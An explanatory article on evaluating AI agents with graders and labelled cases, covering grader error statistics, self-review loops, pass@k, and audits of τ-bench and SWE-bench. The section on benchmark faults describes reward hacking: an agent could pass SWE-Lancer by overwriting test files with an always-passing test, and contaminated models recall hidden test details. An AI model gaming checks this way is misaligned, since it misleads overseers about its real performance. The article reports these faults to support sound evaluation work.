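# Evaluating AI agents against labelled cases, and whether reviewing their own work helps them

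## Cases, labels, graders and self-review loops

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It calls a tool, such as a database search or a web browser, and uses the result to choose its next action. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and fill in web forms. To find out how well an agent works, they run it on test tasks for which people have already decided the correct outcome, and count how often it reaches that outcome. Many agents also review and revise their own work before submitting it. Both testing and self-review depend on judging whether the work is good, and that judgement can be wrong.

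This section's example is an imaginary online shop whose agent handles refund requests. The agent can look up an order, check the customer's identity, read the shop's refund policy and send a payment. The shop's numbers are also invented, but the terms researchers use for real tests all apply to it.

### The test

The shop's staff write 100 test requests. Each is a *case*, a single task with its starting conditions (what the order database holds, what the customer wants) and a stated criterion of success. Some cases should end in a refund and others in a refusal, because an agent that pays everybody would get full marks on a test with only valid claims. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends that kind of balance. It also recommends cases on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict.

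A *label* is the verdict or reference answer that everyone involved treats as correct. Staff can label a case before any run by writing down how the database should look at the end, for example with one $40 refund on the right order and no other change. They can also label a finished run by reading what the agent did and marking it a success or a failure. People make mistakes in both tasks, so a label can be wrong.

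The *trajectory* is the full record of one run: the customer's messages, the agent's replies, every tool call with its result, and the final output. For agents that operate a web browser, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the trajectory as a sequence s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, where each a is an action such as a click and each s is a screenshot. Filling in a form may take a few steps, and a longer job can take hundreds. The end of the trajectory can differ from the state of the world, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

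The shop is testing the model and its surrounding software together. The model cannot look up an order on its own; it needs software that gives it tools and passes the results back. Changing either the model or the software can change the score.

### Four kinds of grader

A *grader* is anything that turns a run into a score. The simplest graders make fixed comparisons. An exact match compares text. For example, the string check in OpenAI's developer documentation, *Graders*, returns 1 if the output equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A state check compares the state of the agent's environment after the run with a goal state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one to grade a public set of test tasks. A model plays the customer, the agent deals with the request, and a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state written by annotators.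 *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking graders, draws on the 115 retail tasks in that set.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that under a state check, many different trajectories count as correct as long as they lead to the target state. But the check misses everything before the end, including wasted steps and the quality of the conversation.

A test suite works well for grading agents that write software. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to repair the program that calculates refund amounts. The suite runs the repaired program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of tasks taken from reported faults in Python projects, works this way. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

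Human reviewers read the trajectory and judge it. They can notice problems nobody thought to write a rule about, such as a reply that is accurate but insulting. However, they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

A *model judge* is a language model that grades a run. It receives the run, instructions, and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria to score. Anthropic also uses a refund agent as an example. The rubric in that example covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. A state check confirms that the refund went through, and another rule confirms that the agent called the identity check and paid no more than $100. One case can therefore have several graders, and the developer has to choose whether a run must satisfy all of them or only reach a combined total. Model judges can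 grade open-ended work that string comparison cannot. But the same judge can return different verdicts on the same run, which is one reason Anthropic advises developers to check it closely against human experts.

### The grader's verdicts against the labels

The shop now runs its agent once on each of the 100 cases. Staff read all 100 trajectories and label each one a success or a failure. A model judge grades the same trajectories without seeing the labels.

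| | Label: success | Label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: success** | 40 | 15 (false passes) | 55 |
| **Grader: failure** | 5 (false fails) | 40 | 45 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

A *false pass*, or false positive, is a run that the grader accepts although its label is failure. For example, the agent may have sent the right amount but also promised the customer a second payment, which the judge overlooked. A *false fail*, or false negative, is a run that the grader rejects although its label is success. Simple graders produce these for trivial reasons. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) mention an exact-match scorer that treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. They also distinguish between grading an answer and first checking whether the run left one that a grader can score. If the grader cannot find the right number in a long output, and the developer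 counts ungradable runs as failures, the run becomes a false fail.

Three measures come straight from the table:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all runs on which grader and label agree: (40 + 40) / 100 = 0.80.
- *Precision* is the share of the grader's passes that the labels confirm: 40 / 55, or about 0.73.
- *Recall* is the share of labelled successes that the grader finds: 40 / 45, or about 0.89.

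This grader rejects few good runs but passes a fair number of bad ones, so its verdicts give the agent a 55% success rate, while the labels give 45%. Many papers report error rates instead. Here the false positive rate is 27% (15 of the 55 labelled failures), and the false negative rate is 11% (5 of the 45 labelled successes).

Accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when most runs have the same outcome. If 90 of the 100 runs had succeeded, a grader that passed everything would be 90% accurate. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by measuring how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each rater gives each verdict.

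For the shop, the calculation starts from the totals. The grader passes 55% of runs and the labels pass 45%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would be "success" on 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 of runs, and both would be "failure" on 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.495. Kappa divides the agreement actually gained over chance by the most that anyone could gain:

κ = (0.80 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) = 0.305 / 0.505 ≈ 0.60

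The grader's agreement is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect. The grader that passed everything would score 0, because its 0.90 agreement is the same as the agreement expected by chance. The score is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

The shop needs the table as well as kappa, because kappa changes with the mix of successes and failures and doesn't show whether the grader is lenient or harsh. Suppose the grader still gives 15 false passes and 5 false fails, but the agent is better, so that both sides agree on success 75 times and on failure only 5 times. Accuracy is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.74 and kappa drops to 0.23. A popular scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its makers chose those ranges by personal opinion, and no cut-off works for every mix of successes and failures. Kappa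 also treats the two raters alike, so swapping the 15 and the 5 in the shop's original table leaves it at 0.60, although the grader goes from lenient to harsh.

### Outcome and process

An *outcome score* records whether the agent reached the goal. A *process score* records how well it carried out the steps within its control. Usually both scores are high or both are low, and the interesting runs are those where one is high and the other is low.

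Suppose the shop's rubric gives 3 points for checking the customer's identity, 3 for applying the refund policy and 4 for handling the payment. Rosset and colleagues calculate a process score by dividing points earned by points available, counting only the criteria that apply. A criterion such as "ask a supervisor about refunds over $100" doesn't count toward either total when the refund is $40.

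Their example of good process with a bad outcome is an agent that finds the right product in a web shop but hits a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. It gets full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user has nothing. Similarly, when the payment service is down, the refund agent earns 10 out of 10 for process if it checks the customer's identity, applies the policy, tries the payment and reports the fault plainly, even though no refund arrives. Agents don't lose points for obstacles outside their control, such as sold-out stock, but they do for picking the wrong product, making up a fact or giving up after one failed attempt.

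The reverse happens when the refund agent sends the right $40 to the right customer without checking who is asking. The run passes the state check but scores 7 out of 10 on the rubric. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*, and their method disqualifies such runs. A shop could reasonably prefer to count the refund as a success and track the skipped check separately. But it should not compare a grader that checks only the database with labels from staff who also cared about the identity check. The two would disagree on this run even though neither had made a mistake, and the table would show a false pass.

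### The self-review loop

Everything so far concerns a judgement about a finished run. An agent can also use a judgement while the work is still in its hands. For a refund request, the loop goes like this:

1. The agent produces a draft: a proposed refund of $40 and a reply to the customer.
2. A reviewer, often the same model under a new prompt, looks for faults in the draft.
3. The reviewer or the agent decides whether the faults justify a change.
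4. If they do, the agent revises the draft with the review in front of it.
5. The loop goes back to the review, or it stops because the draft has passed or the agent has used up its allowed rounds.

In the shop, all of this has to happen before a payment leaves the account, because reversing a payment is harder than rewriting a reply.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the self-review loop into three stages: initial response, feedback and refinement. Some systems skip the written feedback and go directly to a new version. The paper also distinguishes correction after a complete answer from correction during the work, where the feedback concerns an intermediate step.

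The source of the feedback matters more. In *intrinsic self-review*, a model checks and revises its own output without new outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its usual name, intrinsic self-correction. Its version uses three prompts: answer the question, review the answer and report problems, then answer again with that feedback. *External feedback* is information that the model did not produce by reflection, such as a test result, a tool's output or a human verdict. If the refund agent checks the amount only by rereading its draft, the review is intrinsic. If it queries the order database again and finds that the customer paid $35, the feedback is external.

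Commercial products can combine a grader with a review loop. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for one such product, describes a grader that works in a separate context window, so it does not see the agent's earlier conversation or inherit its choices. The grader checks the work against a rubric and returns "satisfied" or "needs_revision", with an explanation that goes back to the agent. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is twenty. In *Outcomes*, a tutorial for the same product, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) argue that putting the rubric in the agent's own instructions is no substitute, because the agent would still be grading its own work. They think it would not reopen a web page it had already cited. The grader in their walk-through opens every cited page and searches it for the quoted words.

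This feedback is external because it comes from opening pages. A fresh context window alone would not make it external. A second copy of the model that sees only the draft and the original request may be less biased toward the first answer, but it has no new facts to work with.

External information can come in at other points too. An agent receives some while drafting, whenever a tool returns an error, and it can look up something new while revising. It can also get outside help in deciding when to stop. Huang and colleagues describe experiments that stop asking the model to revise once its answer matches the correct label. Revision can spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one, so this rule protects every answer that is already right. In a live shop nobody has the label, so the model has to decide when to leave an answer alone. Kamoi and colleagues class loops that depend on known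 correct answers as unrealistic.

### Three uses of a grade

The shop can use its model judge's verdicts to report the agent's success rate, to send rejected drafts back for revision, or as *reward*, a score for training the agent or for choosing among its outputs or versions. The same setup may serve all three uses. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents one model-judge pattern both for scoring outputs in batches afterwards and for prompting revisions while the agent runs. OpenAI documents graders for both evaluation and reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well, although the company is now retiring these graders.

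The effect of a grading mistake depends on how the grade is used. In a report, a false pass makes the agent look better than it is. In a review loop, a false pass ends the review with the faulty refund still in place, while a false fail causes another round, in which the agent may ruin a correct draft. When the grade is used as a reward, a false pass makes the rewarded behaviour more common, so an agent that is rewarded for skipping the identity check may learn to skip it.

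The evidence addresses whether the score can be trusted and whether feeding a review back to the agent improves the result. These are separate questions, because a judge can count successes reasonably well over 100 runs and still give the agent nothing it can use to fix the refund it is handling.

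## What a success rate means when runs vary and graders err

An agent that handles a refund request correctly in one run may get the same request wrong in the next. Language models pick their words partly at random, and one different choice early in a run can lead to different tool calls and a different result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two software set-ups, at two randomness settings, ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above its worst. Setting the randomness to zero didn't remove the spread, because rounding and parallel computing still make the outputs differ. So if a developer runs two agents once each and sees an improvement of two or three points, the difference may be due to chance.

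### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs on a case succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on each independent run with probability p = 0.8, then over k = 4 runs the chance of at least one success (pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.8⁴ = 0.41.

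These formulas apply to a single case and can give wrong results if a developer puts in the average success rate over a whole test. Suppose an erratic agent has a 0.8 chance of success on each of 100 cases, while a predictable agent always succeeds on 80 cases and always fails on the other 20. Both average 0.8, but the predictable agent's pass@4 and pass^4 are both 0.80 because retrying a case never changes its outcome. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore calculate each measure for each case and then average the results.

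Small numbers of runs cause another error. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs on one case. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives a pass^4 of 0.41, but this in effect counts some successful runs twice. The standard estimate looks at every set of four that the developer could pick from the five runs. Only one of the five sets contains nothing but successes, so the estimate is 0.20. In general, with c successes in n runs, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n:

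pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates, on average, the chance that four runs all succeed, though the error shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 16 successes in 20 runs, this method gives 0.41, while counting the share of all four-run subsets in which every run succeeded gives 0.38.

Real agents fall between the erratic agent and the predictable one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and on 47.5% of tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would be expected to succeed all 20 times on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). Its failures were concentrated in roughly half the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs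 and solved 89.4% of tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

Pass@k suits work where somebody can pick the good run out of several, as when a programmer collects four versions of a repair and keeps the one that works. It is less suitable when the run is picked by an unreliable grade. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass^k for agents that act without a person checking them. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare workflows, treats pass^3 as its operational measure because every case has to succeed.

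That argument needs some care because pass^k describes repeated runs of the same case, while a shop mostly meets different customers. The chance of handling three randomly chosen requests in a row depends only on the average success rate, so it is 0.8³, or 0.51, for both the erratic and the predictable agent. Pass^k adds information about whether failures can be foreseen. The shop can send the 20 kinds of request that the predictable agent always fails to its staff, but it can't do this with the erratic agent, which may fail on any request.

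Pass@k can also help explain an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on Li and colleagues' tasks. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in the five business areas, but pass@20 barely changed. This is consistent with the model becoming more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes and improving little on the rest.

### Partial credit, cost and severity

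Under pass-or-fail scoring, a report with one wrong figure gets the same score as an empty page. Partial credit is better when the sound parts of the work are useful on their own. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 200 professional tasks, most of which end in a spreadsheet, a report or a slide deck. Each task has about 71 criteria weighted from 1 to 5, and the score is the weighted share that the agent meets. Partial credit would be misleading for refunds, because sending the right amount to the wrong customer is still a failure.

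Any score that extra attempts or longer runs can raise should be reported with its cost. Pass@k, for example, always rises with more attempts unless success is certain or impossible. In Singh and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9%, a difference within statistical noise, but Gemini's runs cost less than a sixth as much.

Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose one refund agent wrongly refuses ten valid requests, and each costs $5 of staff time to fix. Another makes only five errors, but two of them each send $500 to a stranger. The first agent has cost the shop $50, and the second more than $1,000. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main fault, which gives a rough idea of severity. In 28% of o3-pro's failures and 2% of Claude Opus 5's, the main fault was a change that went through and left the records wrong.

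### How grader errors change the success rate

All of this assumes a grader that is always right. With a fallible grader, the passes include both real successes and false passes. Adding the two gives the observed success rate:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

The following figures use a grader with a recall of 0.90 and a false-pass rate (the share of failed runs it accepts) of 0.20.

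| True success rate | Successes passed, per 100 runs | Failures passed, per 100 runs | Observed rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 27% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 36 | 12 | 48% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 83% | 0.98 |

The grader overstates true success rates below 67% and understates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this threshold, which is the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates, here 0.20 / 0.30.

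Differences between agents shrink as well. The agents at 40% and 10% are 30 points apart, but their observed rates are only 21 points apart, because the grader multiplies every gap by recall minus false-pass rate, here 0.7. Precision falls from 0.75 for the first agent to 0.33 for the second, although the grader hasn't changed. When an agent rarely succeeds, most of the graded runs are failures, so false passes make up a larger share of all passes. A developer who measures a judge's precision on a good agent therefore can't assume the same precision on a bad one.

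A grader with the same error rates for every agent shrinks the gaps between their success rates but still ranks them correctly, given enough runs. Error rates sometimes differ between agents, though, and then the ranking can be wrong. Suppose another refund agent truly succeeds on 35% of cases and writes such confident closing messages that the judge accepts 35% of its failures. With recall still at 0.90, its observed rate is 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 54%, which is higher than the 48% observed for the agent that truly succeeds on 40%.

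*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two model judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate than Qwen. In both cases, the whole 95% confidence interval favoured Qwen. These were single answers rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic is the same.

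### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (recall − false-pass rate)

An observed success rate of 48% becomes a corrected rate of (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 40%. The developer estimates the grader's recall and false-pass rate from a sample of runs that people have labelled.

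The correction needs a grader that passes successes more often than failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition explicitly. If recall and false-pass rate are equal, the grade carries no information and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, a small error in the observed rate causes a large error in the corrected rate. The correction also needs correct labels and accurate estimates of the grader's error rates, which are hard to get from few labels. Zheng and Hsu found no false passes among 70 runs that a grader had accepted, but the true precision could still be about 96%.

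The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the runs being corrected as on the labelled ones. The confident agent has a true success rate of 35% and an observed rate of 54%. If the shop corrects the observed rate using the other agent's error rates, the result is 49%, and the false lead grows from 6 points to 9. Fiedler's biology comparison got worse in the same way when the correction used one set of error rates for both models, which put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but for one of the judges the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler advises developers to measure recall minus false-pass rate, known as Youden's J, separately for each model before they share a correction. A clear difference is a reason not to share it, but finding none is weaker reassurance, because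 the shared correction also gave a confident result in the wrong direction on maths questions, where the two models were almost tied.

The formula sometimes returns an impossible number, such as −7% for an observed 15%, which means either the sample was unlucky or the error rates are wrong. A problem is harder to spot when the reported rate is exactly zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents in live use that reported a rate of 0% for a batch. If the judge raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is also 0% whatever the judge's recall, so only human labels can show how much it missed.

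### Combining a few labels with many grades

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name for scientific data in general. Applied to grading, the method measures how far the grades are off on average and subtracts that, without estimating recall or the false-pass rate.

Suppose the shop's machine grader passes 48% of 1,000 runs. Staff label another 200 runs, chosen at random from the same agent's work, and the machine grades those too. Of the 200, the machine passes 94 (47%) and staff pass 78 (39%). The machine's pass rate is 8 points too high, so the estimate for the agent is 48 − 8 = 40%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the grader is, though a bad grader makes it less precise.

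A later version adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the machine grades count:

estimate = label rate + λ × (grader's rate on the 1,000 runs − grader's rate on the 200)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, so the developer can choose the value that gives the smallest error.

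*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. With the shop's true rate of 40%, recall of 0.90 and false-pass rate of 0.20, the formulas give the following standard errors.

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| The 200 labels alone | 3.5 |
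| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 2.7 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues, who favour Rogan–Gladen, tested seven model judges on human preferences between chatbot answers and found that labels alone would have given a more precise estimate for all seven. On an easier set of answers, a judge was accurate enough for the correction to improve the estimate. Using the best λ gives a modest gain, making the 200 labels about as informative as 330 labels alone.

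Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even when the labelled sample has a different mix of successes and failures from the runs being scored. If the shop had deliberately labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, the grader would have looked only 5 points too generous, and prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would have given 43% instead of 40%. Rogan–Gladen would still have given 40%, provided the grader's recall and false-pass rate were unchanged. Prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice for a shop that can label a random sample of the current agent's runs. Rogan–Gladen makes more sense for a shop that has only an old labelled set and good reason to think the grader's error rates haven't changed.

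### How many cases

With one run on each of 200 independent cases, a measured rate of 48% has a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200), about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 41% to 55%. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides the standard error by 0.7, so the corrected rate of 40% has a standard error of 5 points even if the shop knows the grader's error rates exactly, and about 6 if it estimated them from another 200 labelled runs. Halving any of these standard errors takes four times as much data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels a study needs when machine grades supplement them, and warns that counting machine grades as labels makes studies too small.

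Running an agent more times on the same cases is no substitute for testing it on more cases. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent cases gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for estimating performance on other tasks of the same kind was 7.3 points. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how the agent does on those 20 tasks, but not of how it would do on others.

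Related cases cause the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the shop's 200 cases are 40 situations, each written in five versions with different names and amounts, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the success rate is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent cases, so the 200 cases give about as much information as 67 independent ones. One remedy is to resample whole groups of related cases when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that judged whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The 65,704 pairs of items came from only 82 papers, so the calculation resamples papers rather than pairs.

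### Comparing two agents on the same cases

Some cases are harder than others, and an agent that happens to get the easier ones will look better. Running two agents on the same cases removes that source of luck. Suppose agents A and B each run once on the same 200 cases. They both pass the same 80 and both fail the same 90. A alone passes 20, and B alone passes 10, so A's success rate is 50% and B's is 45%.

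McNemar's test uses only the 30 cases on which the agents differ. If A and B were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would be about 0.10. This is weak evidence for A. If A and B had scored 50% and 45% on separate sets of 200 cases, the probability of a difference at least that large between equally good agents would have been about 0.32. Pairing requires no extra runs and cuts the standard error of the 5-point difference from 5.0 points to 2.7.

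Pairing doesn't correct for a biased grader, though. Fiedler's two models answered the same biology questions, and the analysis paired their results by question, but the judges still favoured the wrong model. If a judge accepts more of one agent's failures, the extra false passes count as wins for that agent.

### Held-out cases

A developer who tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score is selecting partly for luck. Suppose the developer tests 20 equally good prompts on the same cases, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues found for several agents. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points above the true rate, and the developer would report that difference as progress even though the agent had not improved.

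The shop therefore needs held-out cases that it uses only for the final measurement, not for training, prompt design or selection. Near copies of a case have to stay on the same side of the split, because a rewritten version of a development case is hardly new to the agent. Singh and colleagues keep their 200 test tasks private and have published 10 others for developers.

Graders need held-out labels for the same reason. If a team rewrites its judge's instructions until they match 200 human verdicts, the judge's recall on those 200 will overstate its recall on new cases, and any correction based on it will be wrong. Zheng and Hsu used their human labels only to measure the graders, never to adjust prompts or thresholds. Holding cases back is hard when each label takes an expert's time, and the held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that checks the held-out score after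 every change and keeps the changes that raise it is selecting on those cases too.

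## How often benchmark tests and labels turn out to be wrong

The corrections for grader error rely on two unsafe assumptions, that the labels are right and that every case has a solution. Several groups have checked widely used benchmarks, which are shared sets of cases with their graders, and found faults common enough to change scores and rankings.

### Task validity and outcome validity

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 popular benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience of building tests. In the checklist, *task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and *outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has completed the task.

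A refund case lacks task validity if the order is missing from the shop's database, because even a perfect agent can't find it. It lacks outcome validity if the agent sends the right refund but the grader fails the run because the reply says "forty dollars" instead of "$40".

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten left out information that readers need to interpret the scores.

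One of the ten was τ-bench, the customer-service test that compares the final database with a goal state. In some airline tasks, a customer asks to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and refuse, so the goal state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also produces that state. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 35% on the airline tasks.

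Repeating the runs doesn't expose the problem. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. An agent whose software crashed at the start of each conversation would get the same score.

The goal state in these tasks is correct, but the check scores a reasoned refusal the same as silence. A better grader could also require that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer the change wasn't possible. An easier safeguard is to run a do-nothing agent and publish its score next to the others. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a trivial baseline of this kind.

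Other faults made agents look worse than they were. OSWorld tests agents on computer tasks, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live web pages. Those websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one leading agent's overall Chrome score by 28 points. By contrast, a fault in SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, could make agents look better. An agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes, though this isn't evidence that any published score was inflated.

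A checklist can still miss faults in individual tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python repair tasks, full marks on task validity because they reasoned that each task comes from a real bug that developers had already fixed, so the agent should be able to fix it too. But even when a fix exists, the task description may not contain enough information to pass the tests.

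### SWE-bench Verified

The tests in SWE-bench come from the fix that the project's developers accepted. The agent sees only the code and a written description of the fault. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second, more intensive review. It covered 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. They concluded that 59.4% had material faults in the tests or the description that made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

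The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required specific details of the official fix. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description. If an agent makes the tool read type hints correctly but doesn't create a function with that name, the tests still fail with an import error.

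In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description hadn't asked for. In one task, the official fix corrected three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Models often repaired that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, and an impossible task would almost always end up in that group. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests are unlikely to be impossible to pass. They could still be too easy to pass, which an audit of failures is unlikely to detect.

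Even 16% is higher than a previous estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. The research group Epoch AI mentions that estimate in *SWE-bench Verified*, its documentation of its own runs on the benchmark, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks fairly, the highest score an agent could fairly reach would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. This left little room for further improvement, and some of the gain over those six months may not have come from agents getting better at the tasks.

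### Contamination

*Contamination* means a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its tasks and official fixes come from public software projects, which many model developers use as training data.

OpenAI first noticed signs of it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had been added to the software in about version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

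OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each task, adjusting its approach to their answers. A model judge rated how much specific knowledge each reply revealed. Because GPT-5 had the official fix and might have revealed it, a second judge checked the strongest examples for leaks. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

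This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but weaker evidence about the effect on scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected or how many points exposure added. The company does report that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. A model that remembers the official fix therefore has an advantage when the task description alone isn't enough to pass.

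Developers can stop an agent from looking up answers during a run. Epoch AI, for example, cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. But these precautions don't affect what a model learned in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the 80.3% score

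SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, of which 731 are public. The best score on those rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

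- AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

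Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed.

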